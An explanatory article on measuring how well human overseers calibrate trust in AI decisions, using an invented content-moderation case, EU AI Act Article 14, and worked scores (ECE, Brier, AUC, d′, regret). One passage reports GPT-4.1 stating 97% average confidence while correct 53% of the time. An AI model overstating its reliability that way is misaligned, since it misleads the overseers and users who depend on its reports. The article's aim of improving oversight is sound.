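# Trust Calibration in the Oversight of AI Decisions: How It Is Measured and How Explanations Change It

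## Oversight decisions, trust and reliance

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an AI system and how often the system is right. It matters most where a person can approve or reject the system's decisions. That person will let mistakes through if they trust the system too much and reject good decisions if they trust it too little. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1980s, first with autopilots and factory controllers and later with machine-learning systems that advise on decisions such as diagnosis and parole.

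In an invented case from content moderation, a user of a social media site names a local landlord and writes that he will be at his office on Saturday, so people should go and tell him what they think of him. The site's rules forbid users to organise the harassment of a private person but allow criticism and calls for protest. An AI system rules that the post breaks the harassment rule and must come down. A moderator then has to approve or reject that ruling, with a few hundred more waiting.

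In one version of her job, she sees only the post and the ruling. In another, the system also gives its reasoning in steps: the post names a private person, gives a time and a place, and urges readers to confront him, and the rule forbids organised harassment, so the post should go. In a third, the system instead cites two earlier rulings. The site took down one post that gave a restaurant owner's home address and told readers to visit him, and another that urged people to wait for a teacher outside her school.

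The ruling is the same each time, and it may well be wrong. People normally complain to a landlord at the office during opening hours, so the site's policy experts might read the post as a call for protest. Nothing in the reasoning steps is plainly false, and the precedents do resemble the case. Either explanation might lead the moderator to look harder at the post, or just make her more comfortable clicking "approve".

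The number of approvals doesn't show whether a moderator relied on the system appropriately. For example, if a system gets 90 of every 100 rulings right and a moderator rejects 10, her approval rate matches the system's accuracy. But if the 10 she rejected were all correct, she approved all 10 of the system's mistakes and added 10 of her own.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The *overseer* is the person or model that accepts or rejects an AI system's decision. *Trust* is the overseer's belief about how likely the AI is to be right, and *reliance* is what the overseer does, such as approving the removal. The system's *trustworthiness* is how likely it actually is to be right, either in general or on the post at hand. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong decision, and *underreliance* means rejecting a correct one.

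| | The AI's ruling is correct | The AI's ruling is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer approves** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **Overseer rejects** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Filling in this table requires a reference answer for every case, either from experts or from later events. In content moderation, that answer can be disputed.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) is the usual reference for distinguishing trust from reliance, which everyday speech and some research conflate. It reviews findings about trust from psychology, sociology and engineering and applies them to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. This is somewhat broader than a belief about the chance of a correct answer. It treats reliance as behaviour, and links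 the two through a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow.

Circumstances often keep people from acting on their level of trust. A moderator who doubts the system may still approve its ruling because checking takes four minutes and she has one. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, operators who were sure of their own skill and doubted the machine tended to take manual control, while those who were unsure of themselves left the machine running.

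Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 300 online participants to imagine that they worked in a university's student support office. Each participant judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with the help of a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them, and then filled in a questionnaire about trust. Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often participants went along with the AI. The correlation may be weak partly because a single questionnaire at the end can't record how trust varied from student to student. But the result is consistent with *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments which concluded that subjective ratings such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI at the right times.

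### Why more trust is not the goal

Lee and See begin with two opposite failures, known as *misuse* and *disuse* of automation. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Raising trust would have helped the mill operators but not the ship's crew.

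Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it corresponds to what the automation can do. They plot the person's trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse.

A person's trust can match a system's average capability even if they have no idea when it will fail, so Lee and See add two further properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is low if a person's trust barely changes when a system goes from excellent to poor. *Specificity* is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. If the moderation system is very good at spotting spam but bad at telling a threat from a protest, a moderator whose trust has high specificity accepts its spam rulings quickly and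 takes more time over its rulings on possible threats.

Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust," partly because greater trust is easy to produce. In the studies they collected, people trusted a research article more when it came with a formal photograph of its author, and trusted an interface more when it had cool colours and a balanced layout. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. None of these features has any obvious link to whether the system is correct. If an explanation works in the same way, it will lead people to approve more rulings, both good and bad.

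People who trust readily are not necessarily bad overseers. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. This is only one study, but it is a reason to measure how overseers respond to good and bad decisions instead of guessing from their general attitude.

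The moderator also has to judge individual outputs, not just the system as a whole. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, define trust calibration as a process in which a human supervisor decides, case by case, whether to trust a particular output. They point out that overall accuracy is of little use for this. A supervisor who knows that a system was right 99% of the time in testing still can't tell whether the present case is one of the errors, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. The supervisor needs some information about the case at hand, which explanations are supposed to provide.

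### Advising a decider and supervising a decision

Most experiments on human trust in AI study people who receive advice from an AI, not people in the moderator's position. The system recommends a decision, and the person weighs the recommendation against their own view before deciding. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside experts. Spillner and colleagues, following a classification by Li and colleagues, contrast it with supervision, in which the AI makes the decisions and a person monitors them and intervenes when something looks wrong. Supervision is more common where the AI is more accurate than people. The difficulty there is helping supervisors notice the AI's mistakes without making them so suspicious that they also override its correct decisions.

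The two settings overlap. *Beyond AI advice* describes a paradox in the advisory setting: people keep the final decision, but the advice can weaken their ability to make it well. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) observes that anyone who takes advice from an imperfect algorithm is in effect expected to monitor it and override its errors. The terms also blur the distinction. Cancro and colleagues use "supervisor" throughout, but their opening example is a parole examiner who has already reached a view when the system's output conflicts with it, which Li's classification treats as taking advice.

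The important difference for measurement is whether the person forms a judgment before seeing the AI's. In advice experiments, researchers can ensure this with a two-step procedure in which the participant answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and gives a final one. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used such a procedure. If every answer is either right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences of first judgment, AI advice and final decision. Researchers can see when a participant abandons a wrong answer for the AI's correct one, or keeps a correct answer despite bad advice.

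A supervisor often has no first judgment to record. The moderator sees the system's ruling when she opens the case, so the eight sequences reduce to the four cells of the table above. When she approves a correct removal, the researcher can't tell whether she would have removed the post herself, whether the system changed her mind, or whether she read the post at all. But the researcher can still compare her approvals and rejections with the correct and incorrect rulings across many cases. This gives separate measures of how well she distinguishes correct rulings from incorrect ones and how readily she goes along with the system in general. *Beyond AI advice* uses the same two quantities to model how people respond to advice.

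Researchers could make the moderator rule on the post before showing her the AI's ruling, but this may change the behaviour they want to measure. In a study of veterinary radiologists that Spillner and colleagues cite, those who judged first were less likely to agree with the AI. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* describes an experiment on pretrial release in which the most accurate human predictions came from people who made their own estimate first and could then revise it. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues found that judging first reduced overreliance, but Spillner and colleagues found that it increased overreliance in their task with student records. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the task. Researchers should run a separate test before applying results from people who judged first to a moderator who does not.

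### Explanation styles and proxy assessors

An *explanation style* is the form of the justification that comes with a decision. The moderator's second version has a *chain-of-thought explanation*, which sets out the justification as a sequence of reasoning steps. This differs from a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text that a language model generates before its answer, whether the overseer sees it raw or in summary. Her third version has a *precedent explanation*, which cites earlier decided cases said to resemble the present one. A system could also offer a *two-sided explanation*, which gives the best argument for removing the landlord post and the best for leaving it up.

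Cancro and colleagues' survey of what systems communicate to their supervisors covers both kinds of explanation the moderator received. What they call logic rationale explains why the system produced an output, and case-based content lets the supervisor compare the present situation with past ones. Some of the case-based systems in the survey show both the nearest earlier case with the same outcome and the nearest with a different one. The moderator's two precedents were both removals. If one had been a post that stayed up, she would have had something to weigh against the ruling.

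Professional moderators, judges and radiologists are expensive and hard to recruit, so experiments often use a *proxy assessor*, a person or language model that judges in place of the real overseer. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, and for about half of the 22, recruiting laypeople for tasks outside their expertise was an acknowledged limitation. Determining whether such results carry over to real overseers requires separate evidence.

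### Automation bias and Article 14

Institutions that put a person over an AI system usually assume that the person will catch its errors. The best-known reason to doubt this is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output automatically. The opposite tendency, to override a system too readily, is called *algorithm aversion*. Lee and See describe experiments in which people handling several tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of them. Later researchers found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots and with rarer faults, so experience offers limited protection against lapses in monitoring. A moderator with a long queue and a system that is usually right is in a similar position.

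The EU AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee any AI system it classes as high-risk while that system is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls this tendency overtrust, but the Article refers to reliance, which is a behaviour.

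These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU legislation in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring among its examples of high-risk uses. Ordinary content moderation does not clearly fit any of these, so the landlord case illustrates the problem Article 14 addresses but may not fall under it.

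Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, and it warns only against relying too much on the system. A moderator who rejected every decision the system made would show no automation bias, but her oversight would be useless because she would also block every correct decision. To show that people can oversee a system effectively, a provider would need to know how many of the system's wrong decisions they stop and how many of its correct ones they block.

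## Scores built on the trust an overseer states

The most direct way to find out whether a moderator trusts a system too much is to ask her how much she trusts it and compare her answer with how often the system is right. The result depends heavily on what the researcher asks, and researchers have not agreed on how to make the comparison. Henrique (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, writes that the field has no definitive, objective measure of trust calibration and no consistent metrics.

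### Questionnaires and stated probabilities

A questionnaire usually measures trust in the system as a whole. The moderator rates her agreement with statements such as "the system is reliable" from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages her ratings. Alternatively, the researcher can ask her how likely each ruling is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A questionnaire score can't be compared directly with an accuracy rate, because the scale doesn't define what score a system of a given accuracy deserves. Suppose the moderator's answers average 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the system gets 90% of its rulings right. A researcher can divide 5.5 by 7 to get 0.79, or rescale the answers so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1 to get 0.75, but neither number is the moderator's estimate of the share of rulings that are correct.

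Questionnaires do allow a weaker test of whether people trust a better system more than a worse one. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, called it "practically unattainable" to verify that trust matches trustworthiness, and ran this test instead. They asked 196 online participants to rate two image classifiers on five qualities, including reliability and trustworthiness, on a six-point scale where 1 was the best rating. One classifier had scored 99% on one check and 80% on another, which suggests that it had partly memorised its data. The other had scored 95% and 90%. Participants gave the steadier classifier the better average rating (2.37 against 2.95), but they may still have trusted both classifiers far too much.

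A stated probability can be compared with how often the rulings are correct. Of all the rulings that the moderator gives a 0.8 probability of being correct, 80% should be correct. This again requires a reference answer for every ruling, and Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many real decisions don't have one. They accept trust calibration for well-defined problems, but object to using it where the goals are unsettled, or where the AI may change what the user wants and so shift the standard for judging the AI.

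Disputed reference answers also distort the score. If seven in ten policy experts would remove the landlord post, a moderator who says 0.7 has judged the case about as well as anyone could, but the researcher still has to record the removal as either right or wrong.

### The signed gap

The simplest score is a subtraction. Write H for the person's trust and M for the system's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

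gap = H − M

Small gaps are inevitable, so researchers can set a tolerance τ. They then count the person as calibrated if the gap is between −τ and τ, over-trusting if it is above τ, and under-trusting if it is below −τ.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that computes this gap during a conversation and displays a warning when the gap leaves the tolerance band. Fifteen participants used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps. The tolerance was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law.

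All 15 sessions were classed as "under-trust" before the participants had exchanged any messages with the chatbot, even though participants averaged 5.0 out of 7 on intention to trust it. This happened because H and M came from different scales. For H, the researchers rescaled the questionnaire answers to run from 0 to 1, which gave an average of 0.658. For M, they used the underlying model's score of 0.925 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In the legal scenario, a participant needed to average about 6.2 out of 7 to start as calibrated. The researchers also did not reverse the items on privacy concern and risk aversion, so participants who were more worried scored as more trusting.

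The mismatch continued once people started working, and the gap lay outside the band on 103 of the 144 steps. Legal tasks had the tightest band because the researchers wanted the chatbot to react fastest where the risk was highest. They still had the lowest share of steps outside the band (64%, against 82% for finance) because the gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the comparison between their two scales. H is also closer to reliance than to trust, because during the session it depended mostly on whether the participant accepted the chatbot's responses, with an effective weight of 0.845, and only slightly on the participant's ratings. M changed only when an observer decided that a response deserved credit or blame. The study shows how hard it is to build a trust gap score, but it provides very little evidence on whether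 people over-trust chatbots.

Stated probabilities solve the problem of scale, because H and M are then both rates of being right. But the gap is still an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a moderator puts its chance of being right at 1.0 for half of its rulings and 0.6 for the other half. Her average is 0.8, so her gap is zero, even if all the system's mistakes fall in the half she was certain about.

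### Calibration error and the Brier score

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents some of this cancelling. The researcher sorts the judgments into bins by stated probability, for example 0.8 to 0.9. In each bin, the researcher takes the difference between the average stated probability and the share of decisions that were actually right, and ignores its sign. ECE is the average of these differences, with each bin weighted by the number of judgments in it:

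ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |average stated probabilityₖ − share correctₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of judgments in bin k and N is the total. Zero is a perfect score. The moderator who was certain about the wrong half gets 0.4, which is very poor.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

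Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is again perfect, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

The two scores can rank overseers differently. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases. Overseer 1 states a trust of 0.80 every time, while Overseer 2 states 0.95 whenever the AI is right and 0.35 whenever it is wrong.

- Overseer 1 has one occupied bin, in which the stated probability and the share correct are both 0.80, so her ECE is 0. Her Brier score is 0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.16.
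- Overseer 2 has two occupied bins. Her ECE is 0.8 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.2 × |0.35 − 0| = 0.11. Her Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0265.

Overseer 1 has no calibration error and Overseer 2 has some, yet Overseer 1's answers are useless for finding mistakes. If the site wanted a second opinion on the doubtful rulings, it couldn't use her answers to choose them, whereas Overseer 2 gives low numbers to exactly the rulings that are wrong. Overseer 2 has calibration error only because she is too cautious. She separates right rulings from wrong ones so well that she should answer 1 for the right ones and 0 for the wrong ones.

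The Brier score puts these two in the right order, but it isn't enough on its own because it can give the same score to overseers with different faults. Suppose a third overseer, Overseer 3, says 0.60 whenever the AI is right and 0.40 whenever it is wrong. She also separates the cases perfectly, but her Brier score is 0.16, the same as Overseer 1's. The Brier score is the sum of a penalty for miscalibration and a penalty for failing to separate the AI's right decisions from its wrong ones. Overseer 1's 0.16 comes entirely from failing to separate them, and Overseer 3's comes entirely from miscalibration.

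### A separate score for discrimination

*Discrimination* is the ability to tell correct decisions from wrong ones. A common score for it is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The researcher pairs every correct decision with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which the overseer gave the correct decision the higher probability, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

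| | Says when AI is right | Says when AI is wrong | Signed gap | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Overseer 2 | 0.95 | 0.35 | +0.03 | 0.11 | 0.0265 | 1 |
| Overseer 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1 |

Poor calibration is also much easier to repair. A researcher who knows Overseer 3's habits can read her 0.60 as 1 and her 0.40 as 0, but no relabelling can help Overseer 1.

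The same thing happens with a language model's confidence in its own decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, which was right 53% of the time with an average confidence of 97%. Rescaling the confidence values cut ECE from 0.442 to 0.157 and the Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271, but AUC barely changed, going from 0.644 to 0.623. Even after rescaling, the Brier score was worse than the 0.249 the model would have scored by stating 0.53 every time, although the rescaled values carry some information about which decisions are right and a constant value carries none.

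When confidence discriminates weakly between right and wrong answers, withholding the doubtful ones also removes many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUC of 0.71. To get its error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it still withholds about 28%. A moderator whose doubts discriminated no better would face a similar tradeoff between stopping bad rulings and blocking good ones.

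A calibration score therefore needs a discrimination score beside it. Scores built on approvals and rejections make a similar separation, between sensitivity and criterion.

### What people believe about a language model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both calibration and discrimination in people who read a model's explanations. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). Each of 301 participants in the United States read 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

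To compare people with the models, the researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw these probabilities. The *calibration gap* is how much worse people's calibration is than the model's, and the *discrimination gap* is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

| | ECE: model | ECE: people, default explanations | ECE: people, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: people, default explanations | AUC: people, matched wording |
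|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the models' default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions, their calibration error came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

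Some of that overconfidence may be due to how the researchers picked the questions. They sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, which brought in more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a participant who roughly knew its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This can't explain the PaLM2 result. PaLM2's accuracy was about the same on the full set (51%) as on the selected questions (50%), yet people's calibration error was the largest of the three.

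In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

People trusted answers with long explanations most, answers with short explanations less, and bare statements least. But the extra text did not help them spot errors. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. Longer explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, and studies of reasoning traces have to rule out the same effect.

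Expressions of doubt were more useful, because people lowered their trust when the model sounded unsure. To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's real confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which it did. Both gaps narrowed, as the "matched wording" columns in the table show. The estimate is slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "unsure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good scores on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with default explanations (ECE 0.203, AUC 0.649).

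Matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with it 82% of the time. In the cases where they overruled it, their answers were right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. This result is less discouraging for a moderator, because if she correctly doubts a removal, she can reject it without having to find the right answer among three others.

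### Telling people about a model's limitations

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people where an AI system fails keeps them from overestimating it. The study used 418 adults in the UK and an AI that looked for melanoma in images of skin lesions. Each participant saw 15 predictions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. They also filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the task.

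The five groups differed only in their introduction to the system. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw two confident predictions, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth saw one of each and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

People who received the warning trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples. They averaged 73 out of 100, compared with 67, and the difference stayed at about six points after the researchers controlled for factors such as general readiness to trust AI. Questionnaire scores showed a similar difference, but it was no longer statistically significant after the same controls.

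This effect is hard to attribute to the warning itself, because the group that saw the warning did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same kinds of examples without it. Perhaps people trust a system more simply because they have learned more about it, even if some of what they learned is unflattering.

Whether the introduction improved calibration depends on which measure of the AI's performance participants' ratings are compared with. Ventura and colleagues used six, including accuracy, precision (the share of the AI's melanoma calls that were right) and recall (the share of melanomas it caught). The gap between trust ratings and the AI's performance differed significantly between the warning group and the no-example group on three of the six measures. The gap between accuracy estimates and performance differed significantly on four. A study that had chosen one measure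 in advance could have reported a significant difference or none.

The set of 15 predictions that participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust ratings were calibrated, on average across the six measures, and adding the introduction explained another 3%. The researchers infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But the AI's performance differed between sets, so someone who gave every set the same rating would also have been better calibrated on some sets than on others. The raw trust ratings are better evidence of whether participants noticed, and the set explained only 6% of the variation in those. The researchers also did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

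Participants barely distinguished between the three sliders, whose ratings correlated at 0.87 or higher. Researchers may therefore lose little by asking only for the probability that a prediction is correct and leaving out separate questions about trust.

The published analysis uses average ratings, so it can't show whether the extra six points of trust were in the AI's correct predictions or in its mistakes. The researchers knew the true diagnosis for every image and have made their data public, so it should be possible to calculate an AUC for each group.

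## Scores built on what an overseer accepts and rejects

Most moderators approve or reject each ruling without stating how likely it is to be correct. A researcher who knows which rulings were right can score these approvals and rejections, and the scores measure reliance instead of trust.

### Four cells and four rates

An overseer can accept or reject an AI's ruling, and the ruling can be right or wrong. The four combinations have standard names in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a flaw in the ruling, and the positive response is a rejection.

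| | Ruling is flawed | Ruling is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer rejects** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Overseer accepts** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

Four rates follow from these counts:

agreement rate = (misses + correct acceptances) / all rulings

hit rate H = hits / (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct acceptances)

false trust = misses / (misses + correct acceptances)

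The hit rate is the share of wrong rulings that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct rulings that she rejects. False trust is the share of the rulings she accepts that are wrong.

Suppose three overseers each review the same 100 rulings, of which 80 are correct.

| | Correct rulings accepted | Flawed rulings accepted | Agreement rate | Cases judged rightly | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False trust |
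|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80 | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| Overseer B | 64 | 4 | 68% | 80 | 80% | 20% | 6% |
| Overseer C | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A and B both judge 80 of the 100 rulings correctly, as would someone who approved them all without reading them. But B rejects 16 of the 20 flawed rulings, while A rejects only four.

C rejects one in five of the flawed rulings and one in five of the correct ones, which she could have done by picking at random. A ruling she has approved is therefore no more likely to be correct than one nobody has reviewed. But because she accepts 80% of the rulings and the AI is accurate 80% of the time, a researcher who compared only those two numbers would call her reliance calibrated.

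False trust tells the site how many of its enforced rulings are wrong, but it is a poor way to compare overseers who work with different systems. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, then:

false trust = (1 − H)e / [(1 − H)e + (1 − F)(1 − e)]

If the AI improved from 80% to 95% correct and A's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, her false trust would fall from 17% to 4%. That is lower than B's, although A would still miss four in five flawed rulings.

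Organisations that learn about bad oversight from incident reports see only the misses. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database for cases where people had relied on an AI without checking it properly, and found more of them as AI spread. None of the four rates can be calculated from such a count, because the database doesn't record how many outputs people accepted or rejected without incident.

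Some outputs of language models are only partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and the table has no cell for them. A ruling can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the system rightly removed the landlord post but claimed that it contained a home address. If a moderator rejected the ruling because of that mistake, the rejection would count as a false alarm. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that records separately whether the AI's explanation was correct.

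### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer can raise her hit rate just by rejecting more rulings, but this also raises her false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory separates her readiness to reject from her ability to spot flaws. It assumes that each ruling looks more or less suspect to her, and that she rejects any ruling that looks more suspect than some cut-off. Flawed rulings look more suspect on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap.

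The model assumes that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for flawed rulings and one for correct ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is how far her cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks. A lower c means she rejects more readily.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.2) is −0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64.

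- For Overseer A, d′ = −0.84 + 1.64 = 0.80, and c = 1.24.
- For Overseer B, d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and c = 0.
- For Overseer C, d′ = −0.84 + 0.84 = 0, and c = 0.84.

If A became readier to reject and her criterion dropped to 0, she would catch about 13 of the 20 flawed rulings instead of four, but she would also block about 28 correct rulings instead of four. Her d′ would still be 0.80, because she would be no better at telling the two kinds of ruling apart. The difference between her hit rate and false-alarm rate would rise from 15 to 31 percentage points, and a researcher could wrongly conclude from this that she had improved.

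Under the same assumptions, d′ converts into the AUC that researchers calculate from stated probabilities. The AUC would be 0.71 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.5 for C. But a single pair of rates isn't enough to check whether the two curves have equal width. The formulas also fail when an overseer catches every flaw or none, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to each cell.

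A bigger practical problem is that good AI systems make few errors, so there are few chances to observe a hit. With only 20 flawed rulings, the standard error of d′ is about 0.40 for A and 0.36 for B. The gap of 0.88 between them is therefore only about 1.6 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about two. A researcher could be confident that B rejects more rulings than A, but not that B is better at spotting flaws.

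Adding flawed rulings makes the difference between A and B easier to detect. If they kept the same rates on 100 flawed and 100 correct rulings, the gap would be 2.7 standard errors. But people may reject more readily when half of what they see is wrong, so the criterion measured in such an experiment may not hold in a job where errors are rare. A's false trust would be 46% in the experiment, so that score would not carry over to the job either.

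### What each mistake costs

Neither d′ nor c says how readily an overseer should reject, because that depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

cost = 10 × misses + 1 × false alarms

A's decisions then cost 164, B's 56 and C's 176. Accepting everything would cost 200 and rejecting everything 80, so the site would do better to ignore the AI than to have A or C review it.

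If a false alarm instead counts ten times as much as a miss, A's weighted error total is 56 and B's is 164, while accepting everything gives a total of only 20. It isn't obvious which weighting suits content moderation better. Approving a flawed removal can silence a legitimate protest, and rejecting a correct one can leave up a call to harass someone. The site has to decide how bad each error is before anyone can judge whether its moderators rely on the AI too much.

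The level of doubt at which an overseer should reject a ruling depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose she thinks the ruling has probability p of being flawed, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Accepting then has an expected loss of 10p and rejecting has an expected loss of 1 − p, so she should reject whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If three in ten policy experts would leave the landlord post up, and she takes that as a 30% chance that the removal is wrong, she should reject the removal even though it is probably right. If both mistakes were equally bad, she should reject only above 50%, so she should accept it. An overseer whose stated trust is perfectly calibrated can therefore rely on the AI too much or too little if she rejects at the wrong level of doubt.

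*Regret* is the extra cost of an overseer's decisions compared with the best she could have done with the information she had. If her sensitivity is fixed, the best she can do is to choose the right criterion:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(correct rulings × cost of a false alarm) / (flawed rulings × cost of a miss)]

With 80 correct rulings, 20 flawed ones and a miss ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the term in square brackets is 0.4. The best criterion is −1.14 for A and −0.54 for B. The formula doesn't work for C because her d′ is 0, but she does the least harm by rejecting everything.

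| | Actual cost | Lowest cost with the same d′ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 164 | 74 | 90 |
| Overseer B | 56 | 47 | 9 |
| Overseer C | 176 | 80 | 96 |

More than half of A's penalty comes from not rejecting readily enough. But to lower it to 74, she would have to reject about 80 of the 100 rulings, which is barely better than rejecting them all. When both kinds of mistake count equally, her criterion is almost ideal. She makes 20 mistakes, and the best criterion would reduce that only to about 19.5, so to improve much she would have to get better at spotting flaws.

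Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to people who receive advice from an AI in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong, partly because it treats all mistakes alike. Under this definition, following bad advice counts the same whether the person's own judgment was about as likely as the AI's to be right or much more likely to be right.

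They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who knows, from everything visible in each case, whether the AI or the person is the better bet. They then compare four payoffs:

- The *baseline* is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better overall.
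- The *benchmark*, R, is the payoff of the ideal decision-maker.
- The *constrained benchmark*, Rᵐ, is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did, but can choose the cases.
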